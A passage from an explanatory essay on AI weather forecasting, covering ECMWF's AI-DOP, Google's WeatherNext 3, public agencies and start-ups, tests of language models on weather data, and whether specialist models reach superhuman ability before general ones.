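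ECMWF is also trying to forecast without the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a prototype that learns only from measurements such as satellite soundings, balloon readings and ships' reports. It processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour steps, then forecasts what the instruments will measure next. It now runs daily on live data, which can arrive late, contain errors or be missing, and its forecasts can be ready within minutes of the latest measurements. AI-DOP is still experimental and so far uses only some of the available instruments. If it succeeds, learned models will still need satellites but will no longer need physics software to start a forecast.

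Other public agencies are adopting learned models. NOAA, the US government's weather agency, has its own model, AI-GEFS, which hurricane forecasters can view alongside Google's. Israel's weather service uses an Nvidia model to produce detailed local forecasts, and its director told Pipeline that this takes 90% less computing time than a conventional model.

Google has a commercial reason to pay for weather models. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced that the forecasts would appear in Search, Maps and the Gemini app, which many people already use to check the weather. Google also offers the data to businesses through its cloud service, including predictions of sunshine and of wind at turbine height. In August it released the weights of WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model for anyone to use, but Gear Live reports that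 it has kept those of WeatherNext 3 private. A start-up or a poor country's weather service can therefore get a free model that is about a year behind the best.

Start-ups have to sell something more specific. TechRound names farmers and energy companies as likely customers for firms such as Brightband. Energy companies need to know how much wind and solar power they will produce. Insurers also have reason to buy, since a good hailstorm forecast gives them time to warn customers to move their cars. Public money helps these firms too. Under a two-year agreement, NOAA and Brightband are turning a huge archive of raw measurements into an open dataset for training AI.

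Weather models show that specialist AI doesn't depend on venture investors. Governments paid for the data and now pay for some of the best models, and Google paid for others with money from its existing businesses. Even if the funding claim is true of private investment, the pattern it describes could have had almost no effect on which kind of system mastered weather prediction.

### Whether language models can forecast alone

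No language model working alone seems to have come close to these results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches specialist models at making numerical forecasts. Researchers mostly use such agents to interpret warnings or coordinate a response.

The direct tests are less informative than they sound. *Zephyrus* (2025) tested language models on questions about weather data. They answered 17% correctly without the data, which mainly shows that a model can't describe weather it hasn't seen. The best version reached about 61% when the models could write and run programs to examine the data. With these tools, the models were good at simple analysis, but all of them failed completely at global forecasts covering three months.

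Developers have also adapted a language model to weather data. *ClimateLLM* (2025) reports that this hybrid beat two research models, ClimaX and ClimODE, on nearly every long-range measure. For air pressure patterns six days ahead, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome, compared with 0.61 for the better of the other two. But the comparison doesn't include GraphCast or GenCast, so it isn't evidence that the hybrid would beat the leading specialists.

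A fair test would give a frontier model the state of the whole atmosphere and ask it to predict the next state. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the number of tokens required explains why. A grid of 0.25 degrees has about a million points. WeatherNext 3 predicts six quantities at 13 heights above each point, which makes 81 million numbers. If a language model used three tokens for each number, one six-hour step would take 243 million tokens, and a 15-day forecast would take nearly 15 billion. The full set of 64 forecasts would take over 900 billion, about a thirteenth of all the text used to train Ricursive's 65-billion-parameter model. WeatherNext 3 doesn't write its numbers out as text, so it doesn't need these tokens.

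A general model could get around the problem by writing software. GraphCast's methods are public, the data are free and training is cheap, so a capable programming agent could probably build a decent weather model today. That weather model would be a new specialist, though the general model would deserve credit for building it.

### When a general model calls a weather model

Anyone who asks the Gemini app about next week's weather may now get an answer based on WeatherNext 3. The app can therefore give superhuman forecasts, but WeatherNext produces them without help from the Gemini model. On its own, Gemini could say that Madrid is usually dry in July, but it couldn't work out whether it will rain there on Thursday.

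In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters to write the technical discussions that American forecasters publish, using numbers from WeatherNext 2. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its score for professional style from 0.318 to 0.619 and for sticking to the numbers from 0.881 to 0.940. Such a model could save forecasters time and make forecasts easier to understand, but WeatherNext 2 made the predictions.

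In weather prediction, specialist models reached superhuman ability before general ones. Specialist models also extend what a general agent can do, because an agent that plans shipping routes benefits as much from a forecast it looks up as from one it works out itself. However, the owner of a specialist model can withdraw it, and the agent may not notice when a forecast is wrong.

### How much weather says about other fields

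Few fields share the conditions that made specialist weather models successful. Drug designers have much less data and slower feedback, chip designers keep their data private, and lawyers and managers have no agreed way to score their work. Weather also suits specialists because a model that reads only text cannot use weather data, and hardly any forecasting skill is written down in prose. Specialists are unlikely to win by the same margin in fields where most of the knowledge is in books.

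However, weather is good evidence against the broad version of the claim that general models reach superhuman ability first. Weather models reached superhuman ability at forecasting before general models did, even though general models received thousands of times as much money.

The specialists' lead in weather prediction matters much less for the risk of losing control of AI. A good forecast can help a navy or an energy trader, but it gives them little lasting power, especially when rivals can download a model almost as good. WeatherNext 3, like AlphaFold, has none of the skills that would make an AI system hard to control. Those skills depend heavily on language, where specialists have none of the advantages they have in weather prediction.
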